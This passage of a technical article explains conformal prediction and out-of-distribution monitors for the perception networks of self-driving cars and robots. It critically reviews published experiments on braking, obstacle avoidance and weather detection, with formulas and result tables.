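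To test unfamiliar conditions, they simulated vehicles at 80 metres, beyond the 75-metre limit of the training data, with weak signals and up to 8 of the radar's 16 channels missing. The evidential network came out ahead at separating the degraded samples from the others, with an AUROC between 0.974 and 0.991, compared with 0.941 to 0.959 for the ensemble. This is a better result for evidential learning than those on Cityscapes and ImageNet, but it says little about use on the road. The score behind these figures is

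$$\text{Risk} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(|\theta_i - g_i|^2 + \sigma_i^2\big)},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the estimated direction, $g_i$ the true one and $\sigma_i$ the predicted standard deviation. A moving car doesn't know $g_i$, so it can't compute this score or set an alarm threshold on it. It could use $\sigma_i$ alone, but Kulkarni and Reddy give no AUROC for that.

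## How does conformal prediction attach an error rate to an output?

Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with an interval, or a single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the right answer lies inside. Engineers choose the error rate $\alpha$, for example 10%. The method works with any trained network and doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set.

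Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. Its name comes from splitting the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. The steps are:

1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which measures how unusual the answer $y$ would be for the input $x$, judging by the training data. For a distance network $f$, the simplest choice is the absolute error, $|y - f(x)|$.
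2. Compute the score of each of the $n$ calibration examples.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}.$$

Suppose the engineers of the braking car have 99 calibration images with known distances and want an error rate of 10%. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so they sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.4 metres, an estimate of 20 metres becomes an interval from 18.6 to 21.4 metres. A cautious planner would brake as if the distance were 18.6 metres.

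### Why the guarantee holds

The proof only involves ranking. Add the unknown error on the new image to the 99 calibration errors, which makes 100. If nothing sets the new image apart from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, if no two scores are equal,

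$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This probability is called coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit the theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders.

The condition that nothing sets the new image apart is called exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the data are exchangeable, so are the scores, because the same fixed function computes each of them. Training images can't be used for calibration because the network has already fitted them, so their errors would be too small and would make $\hat q$ too small.

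A low error rate requires many labelled calibration examples. With eight examples and a 10% error rate, $k$ is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to return every possible distance. The smallest usable calibration set has $1/\alpha - 1$ examples, which is 9 for an error rate of 10%, 999 for 0.1%, and 999,999 for one in a million.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. The long-run coverage with any one set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. With 99 examples, the standard deviation of coverage is 3 percentage points, so one car might achieve 87% and another 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

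### Choosing the score

Any score gives the same coverage, but a poor one gives intervals too wide to be useful. With the absolute error as the score, every interval has the same width, whether the obstacle is clear or barely visible. If the network also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, engineers can use $|y-f(x)|/\sigma(x)$ as the score, and the interval becomes $f(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$. If $\hat q$ is 2, the ensemble in the previous section, with a standard deviation of 0.88 metres, would get an interval of ±1.76 metres, while an easier image with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres would get ±0.8 metres. If the predicted deviations were unrelated to the actual errors, coverage would still be 90%, but a wider interval would not indicate a larger likely error.

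*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) instead learns the score from 13 features of each detected object, including its size, its position in the image and the detector's confidence. Compared with the standard method, this narrowed the intervals from 102 to 51 pixels at the same 90% coverage. The learned score added about 3.5 milliseconds per frame on a small computer, which still processed 39 frames a second.

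For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the softmax output of the correct class. If $\hat q$ is 0.96, the set contains every class with an output of at least 0.04. The earlier outputs of 0.936 for "car", 0.047 for "lorry" and 0.017 for "cyclist" would give the set {car, lorry}.

The same idea applies to object outlines. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) returns several candidate outlines for one object, with the aim that at least one matches well. For vehicles, the target was a match above 0.842 in 90% of cases, measured as the area shared by the two outlines divided by the total area they cover. Coverage on the test data was close to the target. The method doesn't identify which candidate matches well, so a planner would have to keep clear of them all.

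### Alarms for traffic signs and a mobile robot

In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) used prediction sets to build a monitor. If the set contains one label, the monitor accepts the prediction. If it contains several, the monitor rejects the prediction and raises an alarm so that a person can step in. The monitor gives a separate output for an empty set, because an empty set may mean that the input is unlike the training data.

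Their monitor uses p-values, which give almost the same sets as the quantile above. For each candidate label $j$, it computes the share of calibration scores at least as large as the score the new input would have with that label:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\text{number of calibration scores} \ge s(x,j)}{n}.$$

The set contains every label with a p-value of at least the chosen error rate $\alpha$. For one image of a left-turn sign, the set contained four signs at error rates between 0.1% and 0.3%, two at rates between 0.3% and 1.8%, and only the correct sign at higher rates up to 10%.

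The monitor was tested on German traffic signs (26,640 images in 43 classes) and on a wall-following robot (5,456 readings from 24 ultrasound sensors, with four possible actions). Without the monitor, the networks were right for 96.5% of the signs and 86.8% of the robot's actions.

Raw images have too many dimensions to compare quickly, so three of the scores below use the features from the network's second-to-last layer. The "15 neighbours" score counts how many of the 15 closest training examples have a label other than the candidate label. "Nearest neighbour" divides the distance to the closest example with the candidate label by the distance to the closest example with any other label. "Class centre" takes the same ratio using distances to the average features of each class. "Softmax margin" is the highest output for any other label minus the output for the candidate label.

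| Data | Score | Errors, 1% target | Alarms, 1% target | Errors, 2% target | Alarms, 2% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 15 neighbours | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | Nearest neighbour | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Class centre | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Traffic signs | Softmax margin | 0.9% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Robot | 15 neighbours | 0.9% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
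| Robot | Nearest neighbour | 1.8% | 43.6% | 2.7% | 33.5% |
| Robot | Class centre | 0.9% | 93.9% | 1.0% | 93.4% |
| Robot | Softmax margin | 0.7% | 58.6% | 1.3% | 46.7% |

All the error rates are close to their targets. The largest excess, 1.8% instead of 1%, is about ten errors where five or six were expected, which could be chance. But the calibration and test examples came from the same datasets, so the method was tested under favourable conditions, and we can't conclude from this what would happen on another day or in another building.

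The alarm rates differ far more than the error rates. On traffic signs, where the network is accurate, the monitor rarely raises an alarm. On the robot, it keeps the error rate at 0.9% by raising an alarm instead of choosing an action for 63% of readings. The 0.9% is a share of all readings, including those that raised an alarm. If all the errors fell among the 37% of readings that the monitor accepted, 2.4% of the accepted actions would be wrong.

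Boursinos and Koutsoukos also tried to remove the alarms by raising the allowed error rate until no validation example produced more than one label. For the robot, with 15 neighbours, this required a rate of 14%. The monitor was then wrong on 16.5% of the test data, compared with 13.2% for the network alone.

The monitor worked better with learned features than with raw traffic-sign images. When it compared raw images by their 15 nearest neighbours, it raised an alarm on every image at the 1% target and took 81 milliseconds per image, compared with 7 milliseconds using the features.

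A later version, which Vanderbilt University includes in its list of assurance monitors, takes another input from the sensor to refine its prediction. This reduced the error rate on traffic signs. But two images taken a moment apart are nearly the same, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components*, therefore compares methods of combining p-values that remain valid for sequential inputs.

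### What counts as one example?

A camera running at twenty frames a second records 99 frames in about five seconds. These frames show the same road, the same car ahead and the same light, so an error in one frame usually appears in the next. An image from tomorrow's drive is not exchangeable with them, so the ranking argument fails.

One remedy is to keep all frames from a recording in the same data split. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) assigns whole driving scenarios to training, calibration or testing. This keeps near-copies of the test frames out of the calibration set, but a thousand frames from ten scenarios still provide closer to ten independent examples than a thousand.

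A stricter remedy is to compute one score per drive, such as the largest error in it. With 99 drives, the 90th smallest of these scores bounds every error in a new drive with 90% probability, provided the drives are exchangeable. The interval must cover the worst frame, so it will be wider, perhaps 4 metres on either side instead of 1.4.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used this approach to help a four-legged robot avoid chairs. A pretrained network draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs it detects, and the method enlarges every box by the same amount. Each calibration example is a whole room, and its score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover all the visible chairs from all 2,000 sampled robot positions.

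Taking the worst position also solves a problem caused by the robot's own movement. If engineers calibrate on images from the robot's usual routes and then enlarge the boxes, the planner chooses different routes. The camera then captures the chairs from new angles, and the calibration data no longer match the new images. The worst-position score doesn't depend on the route because it already covers all the sampled positions.

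Dixit and colleagues calibrated on 400 simulated rooms and aimed for 85% safety. They set the internal error rate low enough for the 85% to hold with 99% probability over the choice of calibration rooms. With the worst-case score over positions, this required moving each side of every box outward by 0.75 metres. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot then never mistook part of an obstacle for free space and never collided. When they calibrated on the average over positions instead, the sides moved only 0.05 metres, but the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space in 54% of trials and collided in 14%.

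Boxes this large could leave a robot stuck. The software therefore keeps only the space marked as occupied in every view so far, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. Improving the network before calibration also helped, but the available rooms had to be divided between the two steps. Using 200 rooms for each reduced the enlargement to 0.64 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for improving the network and only 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

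They then tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. With the worst-case score it stayed safe in 90% of the trials, while with the averaged calibration it collided in half of them. This is strong evidence that the worst-case score is better than the average, but weaker evidence for the 85% figure, because 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, compared with one to five in the calibration rooms, so the two sets of rooms weren't exchangeable. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles.

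Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, train a network to draw ellipses around possible obstacles, using a different kind of statistical bound. They too count each trial, rather than each frame, as one independent example. They describe conformal prediction as limited to outputs with few dimensions, although the sets of vehicle outlines above suggest that this limit is less strict than they describe.

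### Coverage is an average

Like calibration, coverage is an average over a mix of conditions. If 5% of the braking car's images are foggy, intervals that contain the true distance in 93% of the clear images but only 33% of the foggy ones still have 90% coverage overall.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual input is impossible in the most general case. Engineers can, however, guarantee 90% coverage for groups that they define in advance, by calibrating each group separately. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors in fog is 6 metres, an estimate of 20 metres in fog becomes 14 to 26 metres. The method requires enough labelled images of fog and a car that can detect fog. Coverage within the group is still an average over thin and thick fog.

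In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated by group on nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. They predicted vehicles' positions over the next eight seconds and put a region around each one. Because an error at one moment tends to continue into the next, they also modelled how errors at different times are related.

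| Situation | Coverage, 90% target | Average area | Coverage, 95% target | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

Lane changes fell slightly short of both targets, and normal driving was well above them. The "roundabout" group consists of pick-up and drop-off scenes, so its figures may not apply to actual roundabouts.

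The regions needed to meet the coverage target can be too large to be practical. At an intersection, the average region for a 90% target has the area of a square with 26-metre sides, and a car that had to keep out of it could hardly cross. The predictor also outputs several possible trajectories, and a case counts as covered if the region around any one of them contains the true position at every moment. A planner would therefore have to avoid the regions around all of them to benefit from the stated coverage. Shu and colleagues suggest using only the early part of each prediction. With an 80% target, their rule kept 3.9 of the eight seconds in normal driving and 1.1 seconds at intersections.

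### When conditions change

Grouping doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration data. If engineers had calibrated Cai and Koutsoukos's distance network in light rain and found a $\hat q$ of 1.4 metres, its intervals would still have been 2.8 metres wide in heavy rain, until the crash.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble present conditions. If engineers know how much more common each kind of image is in service than in the calibration data, and the relation between image and distance hasn't changed, they can weight the examples by this ratio and recover the full guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this case covariate shift. For camera images, the ratio is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

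A more general method, from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), works with any weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that engineers fix in advance. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes it as follows. First rescale the weights to

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_{j} w_j},$$

then take $\hat q$ as the smallest value for which the calibration scores up to $\hat q$ have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage then satisfies

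$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after swapping calibration example $i$ with the new example. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

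Suppose the car has 39 recent calibration examples with $d_i = 0.02$ and 100 older ones, from different weather, with $d_i = 0.5$. With equal weights, the sum is $(39 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.5)/140 = 0.36$, and the guarantee drops from 90% to 54%. If the older examples get a weight of 0.1, the sum is $(39 \times 0.02 + 10 \times 0.5)/50 = 0.12$ and the guarantee is 78%. Dropping the older examples raises it to 88%, but leaves only 39 scores, so $\hat q$ depends more on chance. In practice nobody knows the $d_i$, so engineers can use the formula to help choose sensible weights, but not to calculate the car's coverage in today's rain.

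Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption about the data entirely and corrects itself from its mistakes. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the interval at time $t$ missed the true distance and 0 if it contained it. The method replaces the fixed error rate with a working rate $\alpha_t$, which it updates after every frame:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers the working rate and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it a little. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the interval includes every distance, and if it reaches 1, the interval is empty. This keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ frames then gives

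$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T},$$

whatever the weather does. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the observed error rate is within 7.6 percentage points of the target after one minute at twenty frames a second, and within 0.8 points after ten minutes.

This guarantee is an average over time, so the misses may all occur close together. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, so starting from 0.1 it can take twelve misses in a row before the interval includes every distance. Twelve misses take 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 15 metres.

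The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A car that estimates distance by camera because it has no better sensor can't check its estimates this way. Predicted trajectories are easier to check, because the other vehicle's actual path is known a few seconds later. Shu and colleagues propose recording the actual paths with roadside sensors and updating the calibration as the car drives, but they haven't yet tested this in an experiment.

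## How does a monitor recognise inputs unlike the training data?

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each image is compared with the training images and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Unlike adaptive conformal prediction, it doesn't need the true answer.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish recognising inputs unlike the training data from two other tasks that engineers often confuse with it. One is checking whether the vehicle is within the operating conditions its designers specified, such as a maximum rainfall. The other is trying to predict when the component will be wrong, whether or not the input is familiar. The same score may be useful for several of these tasks, but a good result on one doesn't show that it will work for the others.

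Images can be unfamiliar because their appearance has changed, as in fog or darkness, or because they contain something new, such as a sofa on the road. Many scores detect one of these much better than the other.

### Scores from the network's output

The cheapest scores use numbers that a classifier already computes. With logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and softmax outputs $p_1,\dots,p_K$, two common choices are the highest softmax output and the energy:

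$$s(x) = \max_k p_k, \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

A low maximum softmax probability or a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy also reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.936 and an energy of −4.07. If every logit drops by 3, the maximum probability is still 0.936, but the energy rises to −1.07.

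A network can produce a large logit for an image unlike anything it was trained on, and both scores then make the image look familiar. Neither score works for the braking car's distance network, because it has no logits.

### Scores from internal features

A second approach compares the image's features $f$, the numbers computed in one of the network's inner layers, with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $f$ is from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class, taking into account how much each feature normally varies:

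$$d_M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within the classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that differs from the average by 5 in the first feature has a distance of 5, while the same difference in the second gives a distance of 0.5. A distance network has no classes, so engineers would use a single average for all images.

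The averages can mislead. If the training set contains noon and midnight but nothing in between, the average lies near dusk, and a dusk image may look more typical than any training image. A Gaussian mixture, which adds up several normal distributions with different centres, avoids this particular mistake. So does the nearest-neighbour score, the distance to the $k$th closest set of training features:

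$$d_k(x) = \lVert f - f_{(k)}\rVert.$$

This score makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the monitor has to store the training features and search them for every image. All feature scores, like the distance-aware networks described earlier, fail if the features barely change when it rains.

### Scores from the image itself

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on familiar images only, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the image $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat z$:

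$$s(z) = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2.$$

Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, so a familiar road with a complicated sign can get a high score. They can also rebuild a plain image accurately even if nothing like it was in the training set.

Deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD, skips the reconstruction. It trains a network $\phi$ to map every training image close to a fixed point $c$, and then uses the distance from that point as the score:

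$$s(z) = \lVert \phi(z) - c \rVert^2.$$

The network could achieve this by mapping every image to $c$, which would make the score useless. To prevent that, engineers leave out the constant terms in the network's layers, avoid activation functions with an upper limit, and set $c$ to its average output before this training starts.

A monitor can also use a generative model to estimate the probability density $p(z)$ of an image, and treat a low density as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. However, unfamiliar images can have a higher density than familiar ones. For example, if a model generates images of 10,000 pixels, and each pixel varies independently around mid-grey with a standard normal distribution, the log density is $-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The model would almost never generate a uniformly mid-grey image, but that image has the highest density. A typical image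 has $\lVert z\rVert^2 \approx 10{,}000$, so its log density is about 5,000 lower.

Real image models can fail in a similar way. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. The house-number photographs were smoother, and fog also makes images smoother, so a density computed from raw pixels is a risky way to detect fog.

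### From a score to an alarm

The monitor that Cai and Koutsoukos built for the braking car uses nonconformity scores to raise alarms. They computed a score for each of 2,040 calibration images, collected in the same light rain as the 8,160 training images. At run time, the monitor computes a p-value for each new image, which is the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new image's score.

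For familiar images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.01 would therefore raise false alarms on 1% of familiar images, or 12 a minute at 20 frames a second. Even if it raised an alarm only when a score exceeded all 2,040 calibration scores, it would still raise a false alarm about every 1.7 minutes on average.

The second step combines several p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos used a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a single list of numbers. By drawing $N$ samples from this distribution and decoding each one, the monitor obtains $N$ slightly different reconstructions, each with its own error and p-value $p_k$. It combines these in a martingale:

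$$M_t = \int_0^1 \epsilon^{N}\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon.$$

A martingale is a mathematical model of a fair bet. Here the bet is that the image is unfamiliar. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$ for each p-value. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1, because

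$$\int_0^1 \epsilon\, p^{\epsilon-1}\, dp = 1.$$

The best value of $\epsilon$ depends on how small the p-values will be, so the formula averages over all values from 0 to 1.

When ten p-values are all 0.5, $M_t$ is about 0.20. It rises only to 0.40 if one of them is changed to 0.01, but to about 180 million if all ten are. For independent p-values from a familiar image, the expected value of $M_t$ is 1, so the probability that it reaches 100 is at most 1%.

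Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the p-values are independent because the samples are drawn independently from the same distribution. However, all ten reconstructions are compared with the same image, so if it contains a detail the autoencoder can't reproduce, the ten errors will probably all be large. An image among the oddest 1% of familiar ones could then have ten p-values near 0.01 and an $M_t$ of 180 million. The 1% bound doesn't hold in that case, and engineers have to find a suitable threshold by experiment.

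The third step accumulates evidence over time with a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. Because $M_t$ can be enormous, the braking monitor adds up its logarithm:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta\big).$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and the sum then restarts from zero. Subtracting the constant $\delta$ at each frame makes the sum shrink during ordinary driving. In one of the paper's settings, $\delta$ is 6 and $\tau$ is 156. A frame with ten p-values of 0.01 has a $\log M_t$ of 19, so it adds 13 to the sum. If such frames continue, the alarm sounds after about 12 of them, or 0.6 seconds. If only one frame is unusual and the next ones have p-values of 0.5, the sum returns to zero within two frames.

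Cai and Koutsoukos's other monitor uses deep SVDD, which gives only one score per image. The monitor therefore computes the martingale from the p-values of the last $N$ frames and raises an alarm when its logarithm exceeds a threshold, without a cumulative sum. Neighbouring frames aren't generally exchangeable, but Cai and Koutsoukos assume that they nearly are over a short window, where the scene changes little and most of the difference between frames is noise.

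### The braking test

Both monitors ran in 200 simulated braking episodes. Each episode began with a rain setting between 0 and 10 on a scale of 100, which then rose at a random rate to at most 60. The setting stayed below 20, the limit of the training data, in 108 episodes and went above it in 92. An alarm before the rain passed 20 counted as false, and the detection delay was the number of frames from that point to the alarm.

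The table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms for each $N$. Where two settings tied, it gives the one with the shorter delay.

| Monitor | $N$ | False alarms, 108 episodes | Missed, 92 episodes | Average delay | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 frames | 18.7 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 frames | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 frames | 75.2 ms |
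| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20.9 frames | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 frames | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 frames | 2.2 ms |

None of the 12 reported settings missed an episode, and six also had no false alarms. The average delays ranged from 12.0 to 20.9 frames. In a delay of 18.7 frames, or 0.93 seconds, a car at 90 km/h travels 23 metres, or somewhat less if it has started braking. Those 23 metres are nearly a quarter of the initial gap of about 100 metres.

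The autoencoder is too slow for real-time use when it takes 20 samples, although Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that both monitors are fast enough. It took 75 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer with a graphics card, while a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds, so it would have to skip frames. Taking 20 samples instead of 10 also shortened the detection delay by only 0.2 frames. Deep SVDD ran faster than the autoencoder and raised the alarm sooner.

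The error counts may be too low. Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ with "a simple search" for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate episodes for this search. They may have tuned the monitors on the same 200 episodes they used to test them.

The test is also short. If each episode lasted about seven seconds, as in the run described earlier, the 108 episodes in light rain amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. A monitor that averaged one false alarm every four minutes would have about a 4% chance of raising none in that time. The simulation stopped at the first alarm, so the results don't show whether the car could have avoided the collision by responding to the alarm.

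### Painted lines on the road

The second experiment used a network that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from camera images, ten times a second. Other researchers had found that two black lines painted on the road could divert this controller onto a different path. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their monitors on 506 images of unpainted roads at noon, in clear and cloudy weather, and kept 127 for calibration. They then ran 105 episodes of a right turn, varying the position and angle of the lines.

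The monitors flagged all 105 episodes, but only 69 ended in a crash, so treating an alarm as a prediction of a crash would be wrong about a third of the time. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone can distinguish the harmless lines from the dangerous ones. They also don't report how many false alarms the monitors raised on unpainted roads. Without that count, the perfect detection rate is hard to interpret, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would also flag every episode.

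### Later versions and an outside test

Several later monitors from the Vanderbilt group are designed to ignore details that don't matter to the component. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos multiplies the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image affects the network's output. A badly reconstructed cloud then adds little to the weighted error if the distance estimate doesn't depend on it.

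He also reports a test on airport photographs from Boeing, in which the monitor had to recognise people as unfamiliar after training only on aeroplanes and ground vehicles. This monitor combined the two earlier ones by passing the autoencoder's reconstructions to deep SVDD. The AUROC was about 0.85 on 3,249 familiar and 1,135 unfamiliar images, well above chance but much weaker than the results in simulated rain.

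Another version uses the component's output as well as its input. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, trained an autoencoder that also predicts the distance to the obstacle. They used it in the same braking system to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong estimate. Vanderbilt University also lists a monitor by Ramakrishna and colleagues that indicates which feature of the scene, such as the rain or the brightness, probably caused the alarm. The vehicle could use this information to choose a suitable response.

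An outside test gave much worse results for the original autoencoder. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, recorded drives in clear weather in the same simulator, then used image-editing software to add fog, snow or darkness that gradually increased. They compared four detectors by AUROC:

| Condition | Autoencoder of Cai and Koutsoukos | Ramakrishna and colleagues | Optical flow | CODiT |
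|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Snow | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The autoencoder was barely better than chance in all three conditions. Foggy and dark images contain little detail, so it may have reconstructed them with a small squared error. That wouldn't explain the result for snow, which adds detail. Kaur and colleagues were promoting their own detector, CODiT, and had less reason to tune its competitors. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that success in one kind of simulated rain is weak evidence of success in other weather.

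CODiT examines 16 frames at a time, so it can detect events that no single frame reveals, such as a skid or a camera that keeps sending the same image. Its network learns to recognise how the order or speed of a video clip has been altered, for example by reversing it, shuffling it or playing it at double speed. The network usually identifies the alteration when the driving is familiar, but makes more mistakes when it is unfamiliar. CODiT uses the size of the network's prediction error as the nonconformity score.

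To combine $n$ p-values, CODiT multiplies them to get $t$ and then uses Fisher's method:

$$p_{\text{combined}} = t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\log t)^i}{i!}.$$

Two p-values of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, but their combined p-value is 0.056, because a product that small is fairly common by chance. On video of real cars skidding, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.88 with three alterations and 0.91 with five.

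CODiT guarantees a limit on false alarms if the p-values are independent. Kaur and colleagues used only one window from each calibration drive at a time, so that neighbouring frames wouldn't count as separate examples. But in the weather test they combined 20 p-values for each new window, all calibrated on the same 13 drives. As with the ten reconstructions of one image, these p-values are likely to be small together. The proof also covers only a single new window. Extending it to a whole sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every window, which is impractical. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that without one, the false alarm rate may exceed the limit.

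### Which scores lead on driving images?

Density models fitted to the features of large pretrained image networks currently have the strongest published results for whole driving scenes. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared them with older scores, using the Cityscapes street photographs as the familiar data. Their best monitor takes features from Grounding DINO, a network trained to find objects described in words, and estimates their density with a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network $g$ that maps the features to a standard normal distribution, which gives the density

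$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}\big(g(f);\,0,\,I\big)\,\big|\det J_g(f)\big|,$$

where the determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $f$.

The table shows the AUROC on four test sets. "Lost cargo" contains photographs of real objects on the road, and "inserted objects" contains Cityscapes images to which a generative model has added objects.

| Score | Lost cargo | Inserted objects | Synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
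|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours, driving network's features | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Size of the driving network's gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Flow, features trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Flow, Grounding DINO features | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score did no better than chance, perhaps partly because the test used it to score whole images. Researchers designed most output scores for classifiers that give each image one label, but this driving network labels every pixel, so a few unusual pixels may have little effect on the image's score.

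The last two rows use the same network design and density method, so the difference between them comes from what the network learned beforehand. This difference is largest for new objects and almost absent for rain. The density method can affect the results just as much. On the inserted objects, Grounding DINO's features gave an AUROC of 0.99 with a flow, 0.76 with a Gaussian mixture, and 0.60 with the average cosine similarity to the training images. With CLIP, another pretrained network, all three methods scored 0.93 or 0.94.

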